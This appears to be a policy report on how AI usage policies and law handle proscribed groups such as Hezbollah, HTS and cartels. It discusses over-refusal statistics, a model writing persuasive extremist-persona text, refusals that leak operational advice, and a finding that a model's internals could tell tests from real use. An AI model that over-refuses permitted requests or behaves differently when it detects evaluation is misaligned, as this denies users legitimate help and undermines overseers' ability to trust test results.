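The rule used to be broader in one respect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, did not allow customers to "depict support for" the same organisations and individuals. Read literally, that would have covered a novel with a Hezbollah rally in it, and perhaps a newspaper's account of a real one. The newer wording prohibits providing support rather than depicting it, so the rule depends less on a text's content and more on the writer's relationship with the group.

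Two other changes also narrowed the restrictions. In 2024 Anthropic told customers not to "depict graphic violence" or to generate violent content "inspired by real acts of violence", and both rules might have covered a historian's description of the bombing of the Central Bank in Colombo. The current policy covers promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence. The 2024 policy also forbade customers to advocate for any political party, issue or position. Hezbollah is a political party, so the debate speech would have broken that rule even if Hezbollah had never been accused of terrorism. The current section on democratic processes covers deception and disruption and has no general ban on advocacy.

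These changes probably came more from Anthropic loosening its rules on politics in general than from any theory about terrorism law. But they bring the policy closer to the distinction in *Humanitarian Law Project* between independent and coordinated speech.

The 2026 update also addresses coordination by gathering Anthropic's restrictions on deception into a section on fake accounts, concealed sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent websites. Anthropic explained that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. If Hezbollah's media office set up a site that posed as an independent Lebanese newspaper, it would break this rule too, and Anthropic would not have to decide whether the articles supported terrorism. The rule is useful because it bars a group from presenting its own praise as independent,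 which would make the praise more credible.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) consists mostly of instructions to the model, ranked by authority. Neither users nor developers who build products on the model can override "root" instructions, but even hints in the conversation can override "guidelines". OpenAI also commits itself to several "red-line principles". One is that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", and OpenAI's examples of these include terrorism, genocide and biological weapons.

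That principle does not define facilitating terrorism. A more specific rule bars the model from praising, endorsing or aiding violent extremist agendas but allows it to discuss them factually or critically. OpenAI illustrates the rule with four examples.

In one example, a user asks about ISIS (also called Islamic State), and the model should explain. The answer may cover what attracts supporters, so the permission extends to analysis as well as description.

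The model should refuse a request for a recruitment pamphlet, and it doesn't have to find out who is asking. An ISIS recruiter and an admirer with no contacts in the group get the same refusal, although American law treats them very differently.

A third user is thinking of joining an extremist group. Under OpenAI's approach, the model should disagree without shaming the user, and offer counterarguments or sources of help. This case has no real parallel in the material-support statutes, which cover what people give to a group. The approach seems sensible, since a flat refusal could leave the user with only the group to talk to.

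The last user quotes propaganda, and the model may explain it because quoting is not endorsing. Under the Spec's general rules, quoted text has no authority over the model by default. If the quotation contains an order to spread the message, the model should therefore treat the order as part of the material it is explaining.

All four cases are easy because the wording of the request is enough to decide them. A harder case would be a fundraising letter that never mentions violence, written for a Hezbollah clinic. Nothing in the letter reads as praise for extremism, but whether it aids an extremist agenda depends on whether Hezbollah will send it, which the model usually can't tell. The same problem arises with the lesson in *Humanitarian Law Project* on petitioning the United Nations, which would look harmless to any reader.

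OpenAI acknowledges in its definitions that when a developer connects the model to another program, the model cannot tell whether there is a separate end user, or how its answers relate to what that person sees. A proscribed group's media office could send requests through its own software without ever saying who it is.

### Translating and summarising supplied text

People who study proscribed groups often already have the text and need to understand it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis of the February 2025 edition, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI lets the model transform restricted or sensitive content. If a user pastes in a Hezbollah speech, the model can translate or summarise it, even where it would have declined to write the same speech from scratch.

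The usual justification for letting a model summarize, classify or translate a proscribed group's material is that the user already has it, so the model adds little. This is right for summaries and classifications but much less convincing for translations. A fluent English translation of an Arabic speech can reach millions of people who could not read the original, which is why a translator's work is valuable to a group. Tarek Mehanna's case did not settle whether such translations are a service to a group, but it would be odd if the answer depended on how little the translator had added.

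OpenAI limits the permission when the user states a harmful purpose, such as by saying that a translation is for a scam. By the same reasoning, the model should decline to translate a speech for a user who says that Hezbollah will distribute the result. A press officer who doesn't mention the purpose will get the translation. There is no obvious way to prevent this without also refusing journalists, who often don't mention their purpose either. Since journalists, students and content moderators surely make many more such requests than press officers do, the permission is probably worth keeping.

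### Later versions of the Spec

OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent among them.

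In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old. The red-line principles had not changed, and Mowshowitz found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that several rules would each produce the same answer in many of the new examples, so they "fail to teach the model" what to do in difficult cases. The criticism also fits the four examples from 2025 rather well, though Mowshowitz was not writing about extremism. A recruitment pamphlet is propaganda, praise of violence and help to a group, so a reader cannot tell from the refusal which of these would have been enough on its own.

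Two of the changes that Mowshowitz describes could matter for proscribed groups. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on breaches of applicable law when it explains what root instructions are for. This law is hard for a model to apply, because the crime may depend on a relationship between the user and the group that the conversation doesn't mention. OpenAI also added several pages on using context, including a user's history, while warning against generalising too far from it. If a user mentioned last week that they write for Hezbollah's website, the model knows about such a relationship. Under the warning, it should not treat a user who only asked a dozen questions about Hezbollah the same way.

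Anthropic calls its model policy a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. In cases that nobody foresaw, such as the tenant with the leaking roof, using good judgment gives a better answer than applying the words "associated with". But Anthropic's approach also makes the model's behaviour harder to predict from the published text. A scholar deciding which product to use would learn more from OpenAI's examples, even though they are easy cases.

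### Testing models against the rules

A published rule states only what a company wants. OpenAI conceded in October 2025 that its models in public use did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents the company's own tests of how closely its models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) similarly tests models from several developers, using one model to judge another's answers against the developer's specification. Automated judging makes large tests affordable, but the judging model also has to interpret words like "praise" and "aid". If both models misclassify a debate speech as propaganda, the test will count the refusal as correct.

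Anthropic publishes test results with each major model. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, is dated 30 June 2026 and compares the model with several others. The testers sent single requests in seven languages, including Arabic, English and Russian, across 16 policy areas. For harmful requests, they measured the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. For sensitive but acceptable requests, they measured the share that the model refused, known as the over-refusal rate.

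They ran the tests through the API, the interface that developers use, with no added instructions. They also ran them on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, some of them about safety.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
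| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |

Each of these percentages averages over all 16 areas, so none is specific to extremism. If the areas counted equally, a model could get 16 points worse on extremism and the overall figure would change by only one point. The changes that Anthropic explains came from other subjects. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 on the API mainly because its advice on reducing the harm from illegal drugs sometimes included doses. Its extra refusals were concentrated on explosives, where it was at times too cautious about safety procedures and regulation.

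All four models were safer on Claude.ai, but they also refused more acceptable requests there. For Sonnet 5, the system prompt removed about three-quarters of the harmful answers and multiplied over-refusals by 2.6, though that adds only roughly one refusal per hundred sensitive requests. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile for questions about proscribed groups depends on how the extra refusals are distributed, which the averages don't show. They would matter much more if they fell mostly on Arabic-speaking journalists.

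An over-refusal rate also leaves out poor answers that aren't refusals. Anthropic counted an acceptable request as refused if the model declined to engage with it, so a student who asks for the case for Hezbollah's position and gets a lecture on terrorism would not be counted. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising ("wet blanket") responses than Sonnet 4.6. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the questions. In a separate test of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, Sonnet 5 declined 4.7% of the time, which was still the lowest rate of the three models compared.

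Tests that use single requests may also overstate how well a model behaves. Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which another Claude model played a user, with a persona, aims and tactics specified by the company's experts. On child safety, Sonnet 5 gave harmless answers to 99.95% of single harmful requests on the API but behaved appropriately throughout only 88% of the conversations. The standard for conversations is stricter, and most of the failures were less than ideal responses rather than actively harmful ones. Even so, the conversations are a more realistic test, because someone who wants propaganda from a chatbot can keep trying after the first refusal.

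### What Sonnet 5 did on extremism

Anthropic published separate percentages for child safety, suicide, eating disorders and elections, but discussed its results for violent extremism only in a short qualitative comment. The company's policy experts read the transcripts and judged that Sonnet 5 did well on radicalisation, material support and the legitimisation of violence. On a small number of prompts, however, it was more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to write persuasive text in the voice of a persona the user requested. Sonnet 4.6 tended to answer such requests with an analytical explanation of the topic. The system prompt on Claude.ai reduced the problem.

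In terms of the four categories, the older model answered a request for advocacy with analysis. Anthropic treats the newer model's behaviour as a step backwards, and for some requests that must be right, because a recruiter who asks for a monologue by "a charismatic commander" can delete the stage directions and post the rest. But a novelist may need the commander to be persuasive, and so may a teacher who wants a class to pick apart a realistic appeal. For them, an essay about radicalisation amounts to an over-refusal, though Anthropic's measure would probably not count it as a refusal. Without the prompts, an outsider cannot tell which sort of request Sonnet 5 was granting.

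The experts' remarks on other subjects suggest how a model might handle this better. In tests on surveillance, Sonnet 5 built a scheme for profiling people and then declined to apply it to actual social media posts. A model asked for propaganda could similarly explain how recruitment appeals work and annotate an existing one, but decline to write a new one ready for use. In tests on cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 tended to ask earlier than Sonnet 4.6 what the finished product was for. An honest novelist can answer that question in one sentence. A press officer who is willing to lie can still get past it, but can't claim later that the model never asked.

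When asked for help with an influence operation, Sonnet 5 sometimes refused on the grounds that the plan would fail. In one case it said the platform would detect the coordinated accounts and remove them. Anthropic criticised the model for giving a practical reason where it should have given a moral one. This fault matters more for organised groups than for other users. Such a refusal also gives the operator advice by identifying the weakness in the plan.

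Two features of the tests make it hard to predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so real users may be blocked more often than the table suggests. It also found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic says this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely.

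### Enforcement and misuse

Companies see much misuse that outsiders do not, but it is hard to judge from a total number of bans how much of that misuse involves terrorism. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million accounts banned between July and December 2025. Anthropic can act against an account for breaking any of its policies, including its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so the total could include thousands of people working for proscribed groups or almost none.

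Even a count of terrorism bans would be hard to interpret. It would include only users Anthropic had noticed, and a Hezbollah press officer who describes an appeal for funds as coursework is among the least likely to be noticed. It would also include any researchers the company had banned by mistake. Proof that a group had used a chatbot would not show that the chatbot made much difference, since Hezbollah was publishing fluent appeals long before Claude existed. An investigator would need to compare what the group did with the model to what it could do without it, for instance by checking whether it had begun to publish in languages that none of its staff could write.

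## Which groups count as proscribed

Section 2339B applies only to groups on a public list, while Anthropic's rule on material support applies to anyone "associated with" terrorism and names no list. An AI policy could treat a group as proscribed because a government has listed it or because of what the group does. The choice matters for help that looks harmless, such as a leaflet, a budget or a translation, which the model would give to almost anyone else. It hardly matters for many other requests, because no model should help anyone plan a bombing, whatever group they belong to, and any student should be able to learn what a group wants.

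### How the lists differ

| List | Who decides | Test | Main legal effect | Ways off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign terrorist organizations | Secretary of State | Foreign group, terrorism, threat to US security | Material support is a crime | Secretary, Congress or a court |
| US terrorism sanctions | State or Treasury | Committing or supporting terrorism, or acting for someone already listed | Frozen property, ban on most dealings | Petition or lawsuit |
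| UN list for al-Qaida and Islamic State | Committee of Security Council members, by consensus | Association with either group | States must freeze assets and bar travel and arms sales | Committee, often after review by an ombudsperson |
| United Kingdom | Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | "Concerned in terrorism", which includes promoting it | Membership and inviting support are crimes | Home Secretary, then an appeal commission |
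| European Union | Member states, unanimously | A prior decision by a competent national authority | Frozen assets | Six-monthly review, or the EU courts |

People often confuse the two American lists. The sanctions list, which rests on Executive Order 13224 of September 2001, is easier to get onto than the list of foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs) because supporting a terrorist act is enough. In November 2026, the Treasury sanctioned two Guatemalan drug trafficking groups, Los Mendoza and Los Huistas, and the State Department designated a third, Los Lorenzanas, as an FTO (Nagle, 2026, *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists*). Among the three, only help to Los Lorenzanas falls under Section 2339B. The sanctions are stricter in one respect, since the Treasury can fine someone who did not know they were dealing with a listed group.

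The UN list covers only the al-Qaida and Islamic State networks, and any one member of the committee can keep a group off it because the committee decides by consensus. The British list is broader and includes domestic groups. British law also counts serious damage to property as terrorism, which allowed Britain to proscribe the protest group Palestine Action in 2025.

The lists differ widely on Hezbollah. The United States listed the whole organisation in 1997. Britain first banned parts of it, then all of it in 2019. The European Union listed only the "military wing", in 2013, and the UN committee has never listed any of it. Hezbollah's leaders have denied that the wings are separate, so the European distinction is doubtful, but it lets European diplomats deal with a party that has had ministers in the Lebanese government. The US designation of another Lebanese party, al-Jamaa al-Islamiyah,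 instead treats the party and its armed wing, the Fajr Forces, as two names for one group, according to PolicyRisk's *US Officially Brands Lebanese Muslim Brotherhood a Terror Group Overnight* (2026).

### Leaving a list

The Secretary of State must revoke an FTO designation if the circumstances behind it have changed enough, or if national security warrants it. The Congressional Research Service lists 21 removals up to September 2025. Because national security is a sufficient reason on its own, a removed group has not necessarily reformed.

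Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian group that grew out of al-Qaida's local branch, led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. The United States kept HTS on its list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations until July 2025, so for seven months an American accountant who helped the new finance ministry with its budget might have wondered whether this was material support to HTS. HTS stayed on the American sanctions list for a time after that. Britain ended its proscription of HTS in October 2025, and the UN Security Council lifted its personal sanctions on al-Sharaa in November.

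Judging HTS by its conduct would not clearly have worked better. In March 2025, four months before the United States removed HTS from its list of foreign terrorist organizations, fighters aligned with the new government killed many hundreds of Alawite civilians on the Syrian coast. Anyone applying a conduct test would have had to decide how much of that killing to attribute to the leadership.

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) signed a peace agreement in 2016 and gave up their weapons the following year, but the United States did not remove them from its list of terrorist organizations until December 2021. On the same day it listed two groups of dissidents who were still fighting, which seems sensible. Other listings have outlasted the violence. The Tamil Tigers were still on the list in September 2025, sixteen years after Sri Lanka defeated them. The PKK announced in May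 2025 that it would disband, but the Treasury still relied on its terrorist status in August 2026. A historian helping former Tigers write their memoirs poses nothing like the danger that Congress had in mind.

### Drug cartels

On the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered officials to begin designating cartels as foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs). In February 2025, the government added six Mexican cartels and two gangs to the FTO list. Verza notes that the government had previously reserved the label for groups that use violence for political ends.

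The law leaves room for the change because the Secretary can rely on either of two definitions. "Terrorism" under the foreign-relations statute must be politically motivated. "Terrorist activity" under immigration law is a list of violent acts, such as hijacking and assassination, and motive matters less, according to the Congressional Research Service. The immigration definition still excludes some armed attacks "for mere personal monetary gain", so a cartel's shootings may fit less easily than its assassinations.

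The government argues that the cartels control territory, in some places almost like a government, and that listing them puts pressure on the people who help them. Members of Congress had proposed such listings since 2011. The Congressional Research Service notes that other listed groups have reportedly committed crimes for profit, which weakens the claim that criminal business and terrorism are separate. Critics can reply that the listings have had effects beyond cutting off money. Verza describes the strategy as a pretext for capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and for attacks on alleged drug boats that killed more than 200 people. An FTO designation does not itself authorise military force.

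Listing cartels as foreign terrorist organizations changes who is likely to ask a chatbot about a proscribed group. A lime grower in Michoacán might want help wording a reply to a cartel's demand for protection money. The grower is a victim, but the reply would go to a listed organization and might arrange a payment. A model that refused because of the cartel's name alone would deny help to someone with few other sources of it. A better response would give safety advice and explain the legal risk of paying, without treating the grower as a cartel member.

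### Antifa and the absence of a domestic list

The Secretary of State can put only foreign organisations on the FTO list, and Congress has never created a similar power over American ones. Its definition of "domestic terrorism" creates no offence. A domestic version of Section 2339B would make it a crime to write a leaflet at the request of an American association, and the Supreme Court declined in *Humanitarian Law Project* to suggest that Congress could go that far. The cases protecting membership of the Communist Party would be a serious obstacle to such a law.

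In September 2025, less than two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed an order designating "Antifa" (short for "anti-fascist") a domestic terrorist organisation. Type Investigations (2026) reports that the order describes Antifa as a militant "enterprise" that uses riots and violent assaults to obstruct federal law enforcement. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, objects that no such organised group exists and that the president has no authority to make the designation. The objection about authority is sound for this report's purposes, since the order directs agencies to investigate but cannot make it a crime to support Antifa. Some local groups use the name, but there is no national leadership or membership roll, so it would be hard to say who had to receive a leaflet for it to count as help to Antifa.

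National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), issued three days later, sets out a strategy for investigating organised political violence and the people who fund it. It also allows the Attorney General to recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations. The government argues that police should be able to break up conspiracies before anyone is killed. There is some evidence of a threat. *The DOJ says it won its first terrorism trial against antifa* (Osibamowo, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that left-wing attacks outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025 for the first time in three decades, though the totals were only five and one.

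Critics worry more about how the memorandum identifies suspects. It lists anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender among the common threads in political violence. An official might put the views of millions of nonviolent people under those headings. Tom Brzozowski, a former Justice Department counsel for domestic terrorism, told Osibamowo that investigations under such directives will mostly stay out of public view, so their effect is hard to judge from prosecutions.

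The administration could designate antifascist groups abroad, a power it lacked at home. In November 2025 the State Department designated four groups in Germany, Italy and Greece that it linked to Antifa, first under the sanctions order and then as FTOs. An American who knowingly edits a pamphlet at the request of the German group, Antifa Ost, now risks 20 years in prison under Section 2339B, which does not apply to editing the same pamphlet for an antifascist group in Portland.

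### The Prairieland case

Prosecutors don't need a list of proscribed groups to bring terrorism charges against Americans, because Section 2339A punishes support for particular crimes. They used it after an attack on 4 July 2025 at the Prairieland Detention Center, which holds immigrants in Alvarado, Texas. A group dressed in black set off fireworks and vandalised vehicles and a guard post. One of them, Benjamin Song, shot a police officer in the neck, but the officer survived.

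In March 2026 a jury convicted eight people of providing material support to terrorists, and seven others had already pleaded guilty to the same offence. The Justice Department's *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting* lists the support as weapons, explosives, transport, training and personnel, including the defendants themselves. The crimes they supported were the destruction of government property and the attempted murder of a federal officer. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Antifa existed. According to Osibamowo, the judge asked why it mattered whether the defendants were Antifa or "the Methodist Women's Auxiliary of Weatherford". The jury instructions ran to dozens of pages and mentioned Antifa once.

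The government had substantial evidence of planning. The group brought eleven firearms and body armour, and some members had scouted the site. A witness said that Song had told them to bring rifles because he wasn't going to be arrested. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the journalist David Graham as saying that any administration would have brought some of these charges, "and rightly so".

The rest of the evidence is more troubling. Sledge (2026), in *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Moving a Box*, reports that prosecutors used black clothing and the encrypted messaging app Signal to support the charge. They argued that the clothing helped lawbreakers hide among the others, which is plausible for a group that planned a riot. But Anne Speckhard, an extremism researcher whom the defence had intended to call, told Osibamowo that protesters of all political persuasions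 increasingly cover their faces and use encrypted messages. On their own, these habits are poor signs of terrorism for prosecutors and chatbots alike.

In June 2026 two judges sentenced Song to 100 years and six others at the protest to between 50 and 70 years, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026). Daniel Sanchez Estrada, who was not at the protest and was not charged with material support, received 30 years for hiding a box of anarchist pamphlets and other papers from investigators. Terrorism guidelines raised his sentence too. He and at least three others are appealing, Osibamowo reported in *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions* (2026).

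Political labels can therefore still enter court cases under a law that depends on conduct. Yet the judge's question is a good one to apply to a model's requests, since a user's group is irrelevant if the user wants help attacking a building.

### The Italian collective

Autistici/Inventati was a volunteer collective, founded in 2001, that provided activists with free and private email, websites and blogs. On 26 August 2026 the United States added it to the terrorism sanctions list, but not to the Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) list.

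The Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* gives the government's reasons, alleging that the collective supplied encrypted email, hosting and other tools to violent extremists, including the PKK, and served only people it had vetted and considered ideologically aligned. The Treasury added that the United States does not sanction anyone for political speech. The State Department alleged that militants had used the collective's services to plan sabotage of European railways and bombings of American crisis pregnancy centres, but it did not accuse the collective of organising these attacks.

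Autistici/Inventati denied all the allegations in its *DICHIARAZIONE DEL COLLETTIVO A/I SULLE SANZIONI DISPOSTE DAL GOVERNO USA* (2026). Reddick (2026), in *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*, reports that within two days the American registry for .org addresses had suspended the collective's domain. Its Italian bank had also suspended its account, while condemning the political use of sanctions. Eleven days after the listing, the collective, which had hosted about 16,000 email addresses and 10,000 blogs, announced that it would close. Anne Roth, an adviser to the left-wing party in the German parliament who had blogged there since 2007, objected that officials could do this without any judicial procedure. A listed group can petition for removal or sue, but it may already have lost its bank account by then.

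If the collective really vetted its users and knowingly served the PKK, the government has a better case against it than against an ordinary email provider. But the Treasury did not say what the PKK had used the service for, or which "act of terrorism" the collective had supported. By contrast, Terrorgram, a white supremacist network sanctioned earlier, itself solicited attacks and published guidance on methods and targets, according to the State Department's *Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective and Three Leaders*. A model policy that treated everyone on the sanctions list alike would treat a blogger trying to rescue old posts from the Italian service the same as someone writing for Terrorgram.

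### Choosing between lists and conduct

Lists are useful to a company because customers can look up a group before starting work, and employees can check whether the model applied the rule correctly. Governments also follow a legal procedure when they list a group, though they do not always publish their reasons. When the State Department (2026) designated the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood in March, it said there was "a sufficient factual basis" but did not describe the facts.

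The harder problem is which government's list to follow. A company that applied every country's list would have to include Russia's, which since 2024 has named the "international LGBT movement" alongside terrorists. If it applied only the names that every government lists, it would leave out Hezbollah and Hamas. Following only the American list is simple and makes sense for avoiding crimes under American law, but it subjects a user in Brazil to the US Secretary of State's decisions. The list also changes more often than a model is retrained, so the company would have to supply the current version separately.

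A conduct test classifies a group by what it does, for instance whether it deliberately kills civilians as a matter of policy. The same test can be used in any country, and it does not change when a new president takes office. But someone has to find out what happened, often during a war, and decide how many killings amount to a policy. The company must also decide whether the test covers governments. Several national armies may meet the test if it does, while excluding governments would exempt a militia that takes power, as HTS did in Syria.

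Neither approach works well for groups that govern. The Afghan Taliban have never been on the FTO list, although they are under American sanctions. The Haqqani Network, a faction within the Taliban, has been on it since 2012, and its leader became interior minister in 2021. Under a rule based on the FTO list, a model could help a clerk in the education ministry write a notice but might refuse to help a clerk in the interior ministry write the same one. A conduct test would probably cover both the Taliban and the Haqqani Network, so the model would refuse both clerks. Neither refusal would help Afghans who need to know which papers to bring for an identity card.

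Hezbollah as a whole also meets both tests, since it is on the American list and has a long record of attacks on civilians. But a council that Hezbollah controls still has to tell residents when the water will be off. That notice comes from a public body and serves the residents, unlike an appeal for funds, which serves Hezbollah itself. A model policy should therefore be based on the purpose of the help as well as the group's status. This gives users no legal protection, because Section 2339B has no exception for useful public services if the recipient is in fact the FTO.

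The case for considering conduct is strongest when a group is killing civilians and no relevant list includes it. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force, have fought Sudan's army since 2023. In January 2025 the US government concluded that they had committed genocide. In June 2026 American lawmakers were still only considering whether to recommend that the administration look at listing them, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto's *النواب الأمريكي يبحث تصنيف "الدعم السريع" جماعة إرهابية* (2026). In July the European Parliament asked EU states to list the RSF, citing atrocities in the besieged city of El-Obeid, as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported. In November Sudan asked a bloc of African states to do the same, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Calls On CEN-SAD to Designate Rapid Support Forces* (2026). Meanwhile the United States had listed the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood,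 whose al-Bara Bin Malik Brigade fights on the army's side.

Under a policy based only on the FTO list, a model could write a recruitment appeal for the RSF but not for the brigade, which is very hard to defend. American criminal law partly addresses this, since genocide is among the crimes that Section 2339A covers, but an ordinary recruitment appeal may be too remote from any particular massacre for the section to apply. Under a conduct test, the model would refuse to write the RSF's appeal.

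The same war shows why companies should be cautious about conduct tests. Both allAfrica reports come from Sudan's state news agency, which belongs to one of the warring parties. The United States has accused the army of war crimes as well. A company could rely on findings by courts and UN investigators, and apply the same threshold to the army. It should not rely on one side's account or leave the model to decide during a conversation.

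An AI company would probably do best to use the FTO list for help that a user knowingly gives to a group, and to add a short list of other groups responsible for mass killing. The sanctions list is too varied to use in this way. A group's listing should not stop a model from describing or analysing it. Independent advocacy needs a rule based on what the text urges, since the law on coordination does not depend on whether an admirer's essay is persuasive. The company should publish its additions and the reasons for them, so that customers can check them and groups can contest them.

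## Description and analysis of a proscribed group

Most people who ask a chatbot about a proscribed group probably have no connection with it and want to know what happened or why. They need a description of what the group has done and an analysis of its reasons and methods. A model policy should treat the two separately because their risks differ. A description can spread the group's threats and slogans to new readers. An analysis of its methods becomes instruction when it is detailed enough for a reader to copy them.

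The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post*, a 2021 ruling on a news item that Facebook had deleted, provides an example. On 10 May that year, a spokesman for the al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of the Palestinian group Hamas, gave Israel until 18:00 to withdraw its soldiers from two places in Jerusalem. That sentence is description, and it is true if he said it, whatever anyone thinks of the threat. Adding that Hamas wanted to look like the defender of Jerusalem's Muslims would be analysis, because a reader could accept every reported fact and still suspect another motive. Neither sentence would help anyone fire a rocket, but a text that listed a rocket's parts and the order of assembly would, even if its author called it a history.

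Description and analysis don't have to reach neutral conclusions. A historian may find that Hezbollah won support partly by running clinics where the state ran none. This is an explanation, even though it reflects well on Hezbollah, and it becomes advocacy only if the historian also argues that readers should support the group. Groups that offer people nothing tend not to last, so a model that avoided every finding favourable to a proscribed group would explain such groups badly.

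### Quoting, summarising and translating

Quotation preserves the exact wording, which a lawyer or reporter may need, but also the force of a threat. A summary loses the exact wording and weakens the threat. Translation is harder to do neutrally. The al-Qassam statement ended "he who warns is excused", an Arabic saying that roughly means nobody can blame a person who gave fair warning. It sounds almost polite in literal English, so an accurate translation needs a note. The spokesman also called Israel "the occupation". Changing this to "Israel" would hide how Hamas talks, but using the phrase outside quotation marks would mean adopting it.

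A model can deal with most of this by saying who said the words, when they said them and what happened next. The user should not have to explain why they want the quotation. Translating material to promote a group's cause raises the separate problem of advocacy.

### The Oversight Board on news about listed groups

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not.

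In the Al Jazeera case, a user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared the channel's report of the ultimatum and added one word, "Ooh". Another user reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator removed it. The appeal went by mistake to a reviewer who spoke no Arabic. That reviewer worked from an automatic translation and also found a violation. Facebook stopped the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for thirty days. Al Jazeera's own post stayed up throughout.

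Facebook restored the shared post after the Board took the case. The company could not explain the removal, because moderators did not have to record their reasons. Its rules may partly explain it. Facebook treated passing on a listed group's official statements as support for the group, with exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Until June 2021 it also presumed that anyone who quoted a listed person supported them, unless the user made some other intention explicit. The comment "Ooh" did not do that. The revised rules stated only that Facebook "may" remove a post if the intention is unclear, and they gave no examples of how to make it clear.

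The Oversight Board ruled in September 2021 that the removal had been wrong. It reasoned that people have as much right to repost the news as news organisations have to publish it. It also thought that the removal did little to reduce the fear the group hoped to cause, because media around the world had already reported the threat. Some members worried that Al Jazeera had relayed the threat with almost no context.

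The argument from availability is weaker than it looks, because it would not protect the first outlet to report a threat and might protect someone who reposted a widely copied execution video. Several public commenters pointed out a better reason, which is that reporting a threat can warn the people it is aimed at. Palestinian armed groups did fire rockets at Jerusalem after the deadline passed, and eleven days of fighting followed. Jerusalem residents would have had good reason to want to know exactly when the deadline was. The worry about missing context is fair, but a chatbot can address it more easily than a platform can because it writes the text around the quotation.

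Meta made similar mistakes in the Board's later cases. In a January 2022 post, an Urdu-language newspaper in India quoted the Taliban's spokesman on plans to reopen schools and colleges for women and girls. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, the company removed the post, rejected the newspaper's appeal, and admitted its error only after the newspaper went to the Board. The Oversight Board overturned the removal, noting that Meta's policy already permitted reporting on terrorist groups. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Taliban* describes how the company also removed and then restored a user's post about the Taliban's goals and new government. That post seems closer to analysis than the newspaper's report does.

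In the newspaper's case, the Board asked for comments on how American material-support law affects Meta's rules, according to its *Public Comment Appendix for Mention of the Taliban in news reporting*. The law cannot have required this removal, because the Taliban are not a designated Foreign Terrorist Organization and independent reporting is not a service to them.

The Taliban broke their promise about schools in March 2022, when they kept girls' secondary schools closed. The newspaper was still right to report the promise. A model now asked about the announcement should give both the promise and the outcome, because the quotation alone would mislead.

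In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), the Oversight Board overturned two more removals and asked Meta to reduce the "information asymmetries" that its policies may create between the parties to a war. If a company removes a listed group's speeches but leaves up those of the government the group is fighting, readers learn only what one side is saying. The same could happen if a model quotes one side's leaders freely but refuses to quote the other's.

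These rulings do not show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Oversight Board hears only a few appeals and may choose the more striking ones. But in both news cases, Meta had a written exception and failed to apply it in two rounds of review. The Board therefore recommended that Meta measure how accurately its reviewers apply the allowance for reporting. AI companies could do the same by publishing a separate over-refusal rate for requests to quote, summarise or translate a listed group.

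### The European exemption

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives online hosts one hour to remove "terrorist content" after a national authority orders it. The term covers material that incites terrorism (including by glorifying it), solicits people to commit it or to join in a terrorist group's activities, gives instruction in weapons or other methods for terrorist purposes, or threatens an attack. The al-Qassam ultimatum was a threat, so it would probably have qualified if the group had posted it. A group's presence on the EU list is an important but not decisive factor in assessing whether material is terrorist content.

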